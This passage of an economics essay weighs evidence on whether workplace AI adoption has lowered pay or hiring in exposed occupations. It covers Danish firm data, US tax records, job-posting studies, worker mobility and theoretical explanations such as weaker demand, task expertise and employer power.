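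The later data explain only some of the disagreement. The gap Bonin and colleagues found had already reached about 6% two years after adoption, around the time Humlum and Vestergaard's data end, yet Humlum and Vestergaard say their estimates rule out even modest changes in workplace employment. The rest of the disagreement may come from what each study counts as adoption, or from how Bonin and colleagues estimate trends.

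Bonin and colleagues project each firm's growth in 2021 and 2022 into later years. Many firms grew unusually fast then, as the economy recovered from the pandemic, and would have slowed anyway. If those firms were also more likely to adopt AI early, adopters would fall further below their projected growth than non-adopters, even if AI had no effect. Both groups followed their trends closely before 2023, but this is limited evidence that the projections are reliable, because they fitted the trends to those years. They do not claim that AI caused the gap, and note that a firm's decisions about AI and staffing may be parts of one strategy.

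The decline is also too small to affect total employment in Denmark. Employment has fallen in AI-exposed industries, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that fall to firms' adoption of AI. Signe Krogstrup, a central bank governor, suggested that people who would have joined the adopting firms had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

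For exposed workers at small firms, employment fell and wages didn't, which is nearly the reverse of the Apollo paper's account. But a small firm has little power over what an accountant or programmer earns, because its staff can leave if it pays much less than its competitors. An effect on pay would more likely appear across the whole market, including at firms without AI, and Bonin and colleagues' comparison would then miss it. Their study is therefore more informative about hiring than about pay.

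### Pay gains in American tax records

In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2026) linked a US government survey of firms' AI use to W-2 forms, on which employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax authorities. They selected firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022 and compared the pay of the most exposed tenth of workers with that of other workers at the same firm in the same year. The sample has about 500,000 observations from 2015 to 2023.

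After adoption, pay grew 2% to 3% faster for exposed workers, and they were no more likely to be laid off. The researchers later fit an economic model to estimates of 2.0% in the year of adoption and 1.6% in the next.

The average combines firms with very different results. At firms that reduced their workforce, exposed workers' pay fell by about 6% to 7% relative to their colleagues' pay. Only about 6% of firms using AI said that it had led them to cut jobs, while 83% reported no change and about 10% said they had expanded. In these records, lower pay for exposed workers went together with job cuts, whereas Edlich and Slok see lower pay as an alternative to cutting staff.

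The main weakness is that these firms adopted AI before or around ChatGPT's release, so many were probably using older systems, such as software that forecasts demand or detects fraud. Chequer and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may not capture the effects of modern language models, and they are repeating the analysis with 2024 tax records for firms that use chatbots.

The study's exposure measure also selects different occupations. It is based on a comparison of O*NET tasks with what people write about AI work on their résumés. Its list of exposed jobs includes health records specialists and statistical clerks, who resemble two of the Apollo paper's 11 high-exposure occupations, but farmers rank third and insurance underwriters score zero. The study is good evidence that AI can raise exposed workers' pay at some firms, but weak evidence about customer service representatives in 2025.

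Records of unemployment insurance claims in California are more recent but harder to interpret. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* reports that a tracker developed with the state's employment department showed claims rising among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in technology or worked in San Francisco. The tracker's creators warn that other economic changes could explain the increase. The technology slump is an obvious candidate, given where claims rose.

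### Job advertisements and the Anthropic score

In May 2026, three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. They used the same Anthropic score as the Apollo paper and a similar difference-in-differences design, but studied the number of online job advertisements rather than wages. Their data covered 2018 to 2025 and came from the data company Lightcast.

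They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored 0.2 or more, and found similar results at other cutoffs. This group is much larger than the Apollo paper's group of 11 occupations. They also gave more weight to occupations with more advertisements in 2019, so that a few tiny occupations couldn't dominate the result.

Advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to others, but the decline began before ChatGPT's release and didn't clearly speed up afterwards. The gap stopped widening after 2023. The New York Fed economists conclude that AI may have contributed to the hiring slowdown but was not the main cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also finds that the deterioration in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release.

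The New York Fed's analysis doesn't cover pay, but it bears on the Apollo result. Edlich and Slok's estimate depends on parallel trends, and job advertisements for occupations sorted by the same score were already diverging before ChatGPT. If employers already wanted fewer workers in exposed occupations, pay there could have started to lag for the same reason, and the federal wage survey would have recorded some of that lag after 2022. Employers may have cut advertisements without changing pay, so this doesn't prove the wage estimate wrong, but it is a good reason to want the yearly wage estimates that the Apollo paper doesn't discuss.

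The New York Fed economists also compared job advertisements for junior and senior positions within occupations highly exposed to AI. The two moved broadly in parallel, which would be surprising if AI mainly replaced beginners.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports the opposite. In its July data, advertisements in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022 relative to those in the least exposed, and most of the decline was in junior positions. Revelio, which sells workforce data, uses its own exposure score and its own method of classifying jobs as junior. It compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, while the New York Fed divides all occupations at one cutoff. Any of these choices could explain the difference, so the ADP payrolls are stronger evidence than advertisements that AI has reduced demand specifically for beginners.

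Revelio's figures on firms also contrast with Denmark's. Companies that adopted AI increased their headcount by 27% more than other companies, with growth of 31% in senior roles and 6% in junior ones. But Revelio counts a company as an adopter if it advertises for people to integrate AI into the business. A growing company places more advertisements of every kind, so it is more likely to count as an adopter. Revelio acknowledges that these companies were already growing faster before they adopted AI.

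Advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring. An employer can leave one online without filling the job, or fill several jobs from a single advertisement. Revelio finds that advertisements per hire have risen for six years. If this ratio rose faster in some occupations than in others, a change in advertisements could be a misleading guide to hiring.

### What advertised pay leaves out

Azar and colleagues found that advertised wages had fallen behind in exposed jobs. But many advertisements give no wage or only a wide range, and the successful applicant may negotiate. The figures usually omit bonuses, and they do not cover people who stay in their jobs. An employer could advertise lower pay for new staff while giving existing staff normal raises.

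PwC, the source of the Apollo paper's 0.5 cutoff, also uses job advertisements in its AI Jobs Barometer. PwC sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the technology benefits companies and workers. Earlier editions of the barometer reported higher advertised pay in jobs that ask for AI skills. That premium is compatible with the Apollo result because it concerns different workers. A company may pay more for an engineer who can build an automated help desk and less for the customer service representatives whose calls it answers.

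## Why pay might fall while jobs remain

Edlich and Slok's data can't confirm their explanation that companies keep AI's productivity gains by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. The data don't cover what firms earned, how much more their workers produced or how managers set pay. Lichtenberg nevertheless wrote that "the productivity gains are real" and that employers were getting them.

The explanation is also incomplete. Suppose AI raises a worker's output from $60,000 to $66,000 a year, and her employer gives her the same raise that people in other occupations get. The employer has kept the whole gain, but her pay hasn't fallen behind anyone else's. For her pay to fall behind, something else must change. Employers may want fewer people like her, more people may be able to do her job, or she may have fewer other jobs to go to. Average pay in her occupation could also fall because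 different people now work in it.

### Less demand for the work

In task models, a job is a list of tasks that people or machines can do. When a machine takes over a task, employers need less labor for the same output. But the output also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do.

For example, suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks and AI takes over a fifth of each clerk's work. The insurer then needs only 80 clerks to process the same number of claims. If it lowers its prices and wins 10% more business, it needs 88, and if it wins 25% more, it needs all 100.

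If demand does fall, the effect on pay depends on how readily clerks leave the occupation. Suppose insurers want 12% fewer clerks at the current wage, and would keep 1% more of them for each 1% cut in pay. If each 1% cut drives only 0.2% of clerks out of the occupation, pay falls by 10% and the number of clerks by 2%. If each 1% cut drives out 3%, pay falls by 3% and the number of clerks by 9%.

Weaker demand can produce roughly the pattern that Edlich and Slok describe, even if employers gain nothing, as long as most workers stay and accept lower pay.

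### Work that needs more or less expertise

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that it matters which tasks a machine takes over, as well as how many. In their model, workers can do any task at or below their level of expertise, and must be able to do every task in their job that a machine doesn't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

If a machine takes over the hardest task in an occupation, less qualified people can enter the occupation, so pay falls and employment rises. If it takes over the simple tasks, the remaining workers spend their time on difficult work, so their pay rises but fewer people qualify. Productivity rises in both cases. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) illustrate this with an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks.

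In Autor and Thompson's main example, computers took over the routine work of two kinds of clerk. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost much of their more skilled work, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
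|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay tended to fall and employment tended to rise relative to other occupations. They acknowledge another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks, which is that each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer.

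### Fewer places to go

An employer can pay someone less than her work is worth if she has no better offer. Economists call this monopsony power, and it grows when other employers stop hiring. Azar and colleagues estimate it from how strongly quits respond to pay, using a standard formula:

(value of a worker's output − pay) ÷ pay = 1 ÷ (2 × quit response)

The quit response is the percentage by which departures rise when pay is 1% lower. The formula doubles this figure because lower pay also makes recruiting harder, assuming the two effects are equally strong.

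If the quit response is 5, the gap between output and pay is 10% of pay, so a worker whose output is worth $55,000 earns $50,000. If other employers stop hiring and the quit response drops to 3, the gap widens to about 17% and her pay falls to about $47,100. She still has her job and produces as much as before, but earns almost 6% less.

### Different people in the job

An occupation's average pay rises when beginners leave and falls when its best-paid workers do. If 50 programmers earn $120,000 and 50 earn $80,000, the average is $100,000. If ten of the better-paid programmers leave and the employer replaces them with people earning $80,000, the average drops to $96,000.

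New job titles could have the same effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of computer programmers and their real pay both fell, while the number of software developers rose 7.8% and their real pay rose 1.3%. If employers retitled their best-paid programmers as developers, average pay for programmers would have fallen even without AI. The paper's data can't show whether this happened.

### What each explanation predicts

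The explanations predict different effects on people's careers. Some entries below follow directly from the theories, and others are reasonable inferences.

| Explanation | Number of jobs | Hiring | Quits | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demand | Falls, but only slightly if people can't easily leave | Falls | Fall, because other employers also want fewer people | People whose tasks AI does |
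| AI does the expert tasks | Rises | Rises, especially of less qualified people | Unclear | Experienced specialists |
| AI does the simple tasks | Falls | Falls, with higher requirements | Unclear | People who no longer qualify; pay rises for the rest |
| Fewer outside options | Roughly steady | Falls, with fewer leavers to replace | Fall, and respond less to pay | People with the fewest alternatives |
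| Different mix of workers | Could go either way | Shifts toward lower-paid people | Unclear | Nobody, since individual pay doesn't change |

### Fewer moves between jobs

Azar and colleagues, who found that starting pay had fallen behind in exposed jobs, also used Revelio's online profiles to measure how often people left. Before ChatGPT, nearly 10% of workers a year moved directly to another job, meaning they started it within 90 days. Afterwards, the rate fell by 2.8 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th.

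Departures without a new job within 90 days fell by an estimated 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant. So the drop in departures came almost entirely from people who would otherwise have moved straight to another employer, as the theories of weaker demand and fewer outside options predict.

However, online profiles are a weak source on job loss because people who lose a job may leave it on their profile for months. The measure also leaves out anyone who has not yet found a first job. It therefore does not contradict the rise in unemployment that Ahn and Carollo found in the most exposed occupations.

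The timing is a reason for caution about AI's role. Azar and colleagues' yearly estimates put the fall in moves already at about 1.9 points in 2023, when few employers could have reorganized work around chatbots, and at only about 3.1 points by 2026. The gap in starting pay more than doubled over the same period. Part of the early fall may reflect the end of the hiring boom after the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm doesn't control for a slowdown that hit the firm's most exposed occupations hardest.

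Job moves also fell at every rank and in every age group, while starting pay fell mainly in junior positions. Fewer outside options alone can't explain that difference. Junior workers' decisions to leave depend less on pay than other workers' do, so employers may have found it easier to pay them less. Azar and colleagues say this explanation is consistent with their results but don't claim to have shown it is the cause.

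The loss in starting pay was about twice as large at firms with more than 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50. This could be because large firms have more power over pay, but they may also have adopted AI sooner.

### Did employers gain power over pay?

Measuring how quits respond to pay is hard because employers sometimes raise pay when too many people are leaving. Azar and colleagues dealt with this by predicting each firm's pay in the occupation they were studying from its pay in other occupations.

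The table shows their estimates at five levels of exposure. The last column applies the formula above to those estimates, assuming the value of each worker's output stayed the same.

| Exposure (average in each fifth of workers) | Quit response before ChatGPT | Quit response after | Implied fall in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 7% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 9% |
| 0.57 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 10% |
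| 0.65 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 0.84 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 6% |

Quits became less responsive to pay at every level of AI exposure, and the change was largest for the most exposed workers. Azar and colleagues emphasize that the implied gap between output and pay widened by 75% for these workers, compared with 38% for the least exposed. But the gap started at only 10% of pay for the most exposed, compared with 27% for the least exposed, so the widening costs the most exposed a smaller share of their pay than it costs the least exposed.

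If the formula is right, greater employer power would have reduced pay at all five levels of exposure, but least among the most exposed workers, so it would not explain why they fell behind the others. Azar and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, and it could be wrong in many ways, for instance if firms set pay by bargaining or by internal rules about fairness. Still, it gives little support to the idea that employers' power over exposed workers caused the pay gap.

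Azar and colleagues say their estimates can't distinguish between weaker demand, choosier employers and difficulty moving into less exposed work. They also argue that weaker demand and employer power can both be at work, because when employers want fewer people, job offers become scarcer and workers accept lower pay. Weaker demand seems the more likely starting point, because it can explain why exposed workers in particular fell behind, and it would reduce moves between jobs even if employers gained no extra power.

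### Testing the other two explanations

The evidence on hiring fits poorly with the idea that AI has taken over the expert tasks in most exposed jobs. If it had, employers should be hiring more beginners, and experienced workers should be losing the most pay. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell, and Azar and colleagues found the largest pay losses in junior positions.

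PwC's 2026 study of job advertisements also conflicts with Autor and Thompson's prediction. According to Edlich and Slok, PwC found that roles where AI lowers the skill needed for entry had half the job growth of roles where it complements expertise, and slower pay growth. Under Autor and Thompson's model, pay growth would be slower but job growth would be faster. The model may still describe particular occupations well, and it concerns changes over decades, so a few years may be too short to test it.

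When Azar and colleagues adjusted for new workers' characteristics, the estimated fall in starting pay shrank by only about 6%, so a change in the mix of workers seems to explain little of it. These adjustments can't capture differences in ability that a worker's profile doesn't show, or rule out that programmers were relabeled as developers in the federal survey.

As another rough test, this table uses data from the Apollo paper's appendix to sort the 11 high-exposure occupations by whether their real pay and employment grew more or less than the average for all 321 occupations between 2022 and 2024.

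| | Jobs did better than average | Jobs did worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Pay did better than average | Market research analysts | Customer service representatives, data entry keyers, medical records specialists |
| Pay did worse than average | Database architects, financial analysts, software testers | Programmers, medical transcriptionists, statistical assistants, nontechnical sales representatives |

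Edlich and Slok describe pay falling behind while jobs hold up, but only three of the 11 occupations fit this pattern. Those three employ about a tenth of the group's workers. Including sales representatives, whose employment fell by only 0.5%, raises the share to about 30%.

Weaker demand could explain the four occupations where both pay and jobs did worse than average. Customer service looks more like a job that has lost its simple tasks, perhaps because chatbots now answer the easy questions. The changes are small and the survey is noisy, so some occupations may be misclassified. But the differences between occupations make it less likely that a single mechanism explains all 11.

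### Do people pay AI users less?

Employers might also pay people less because they think work done with AI deserves less. In the 13 studies in *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), 4,956 participants decided how much to pay workers, and consistently paid less to those who had used AI. This was true for different tasks and forms of payment, and for both hypothetical payments and real payments to gig workers.

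Participants thought AI users had made less effort and contributed less of the central idea. The pay penalty held across different perceptions of quality, so doubts about the quality of the work don't seem to explain it. The penalty mostly disappeared when workers did the core creative work themselves, and it was smaller when an employment contract ruled out pay cuts.

Related experiments show that people judge AI users harshly, though the experiments don't measure pay. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI because they expected a manager to mark them down for it. Some of these workers later scored 20 other workers' profiles, which showed each person's accuracy and AI use in an earlier job. They gave lower scores to people who had relied on AI, even though they had been judged in the same way themselves. The scorers earned more for correctly predicting who would do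 well in a second job, so they may have been judging ability. If two people got 80% of answers right, the one who used less AI may well know more. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes four experiments at Duke University, with more than 4,400 participants, that also found harsher judgments of AI users.

These results are weak evidence about salaries. In the pay experiments, participants knew who had used AI and could freely set pay for a piece of work. A company usually has a pay scale and has to compete with other employers, and its managers may not know who uses AI. Lichtenberg reports a Software Finder survey of 1,005 US workers in which only 6% thought their managers had an accurate idea of how often employees used the company's AI tools.

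Data on actual pay don't show such a penalty. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the earnings of Danish chatbot users and non-users changed at about the same rate. In Azar and colleagues' data, people who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than others hired into the same occupation at the same firm in the same city. They may be more capable in other ways, so the premium may not be due to their AI skills.

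A pay penalty seems most plausible for freelancers, because a client can decide what to pay for each job. But the federal wage survey behind the Apollo paper leaves out the self-employed, so their losses could not have contributed to the 6.7%.

### Workers who resist AI

Lichtenberg suggested that smaller paychecks might explain why workers resist AI. In the Software Finder survey, half of workers said they were actively resisting new AI tools. Those who resisted earned $65,645 on average, compared with $81,526 for those who embraced AI. The gap doesn't show that using AI raises pay because, as Lichtenberg points out, managers and other high earners are more likely to adopt it.

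Lichtenberg also cites a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers and executives in the US, the UK and Europe, in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans. Of those, 30% said their main reason was fear that AI would take their job. This fear of unemployment isn't evidence that they had noticed a loss of pay.
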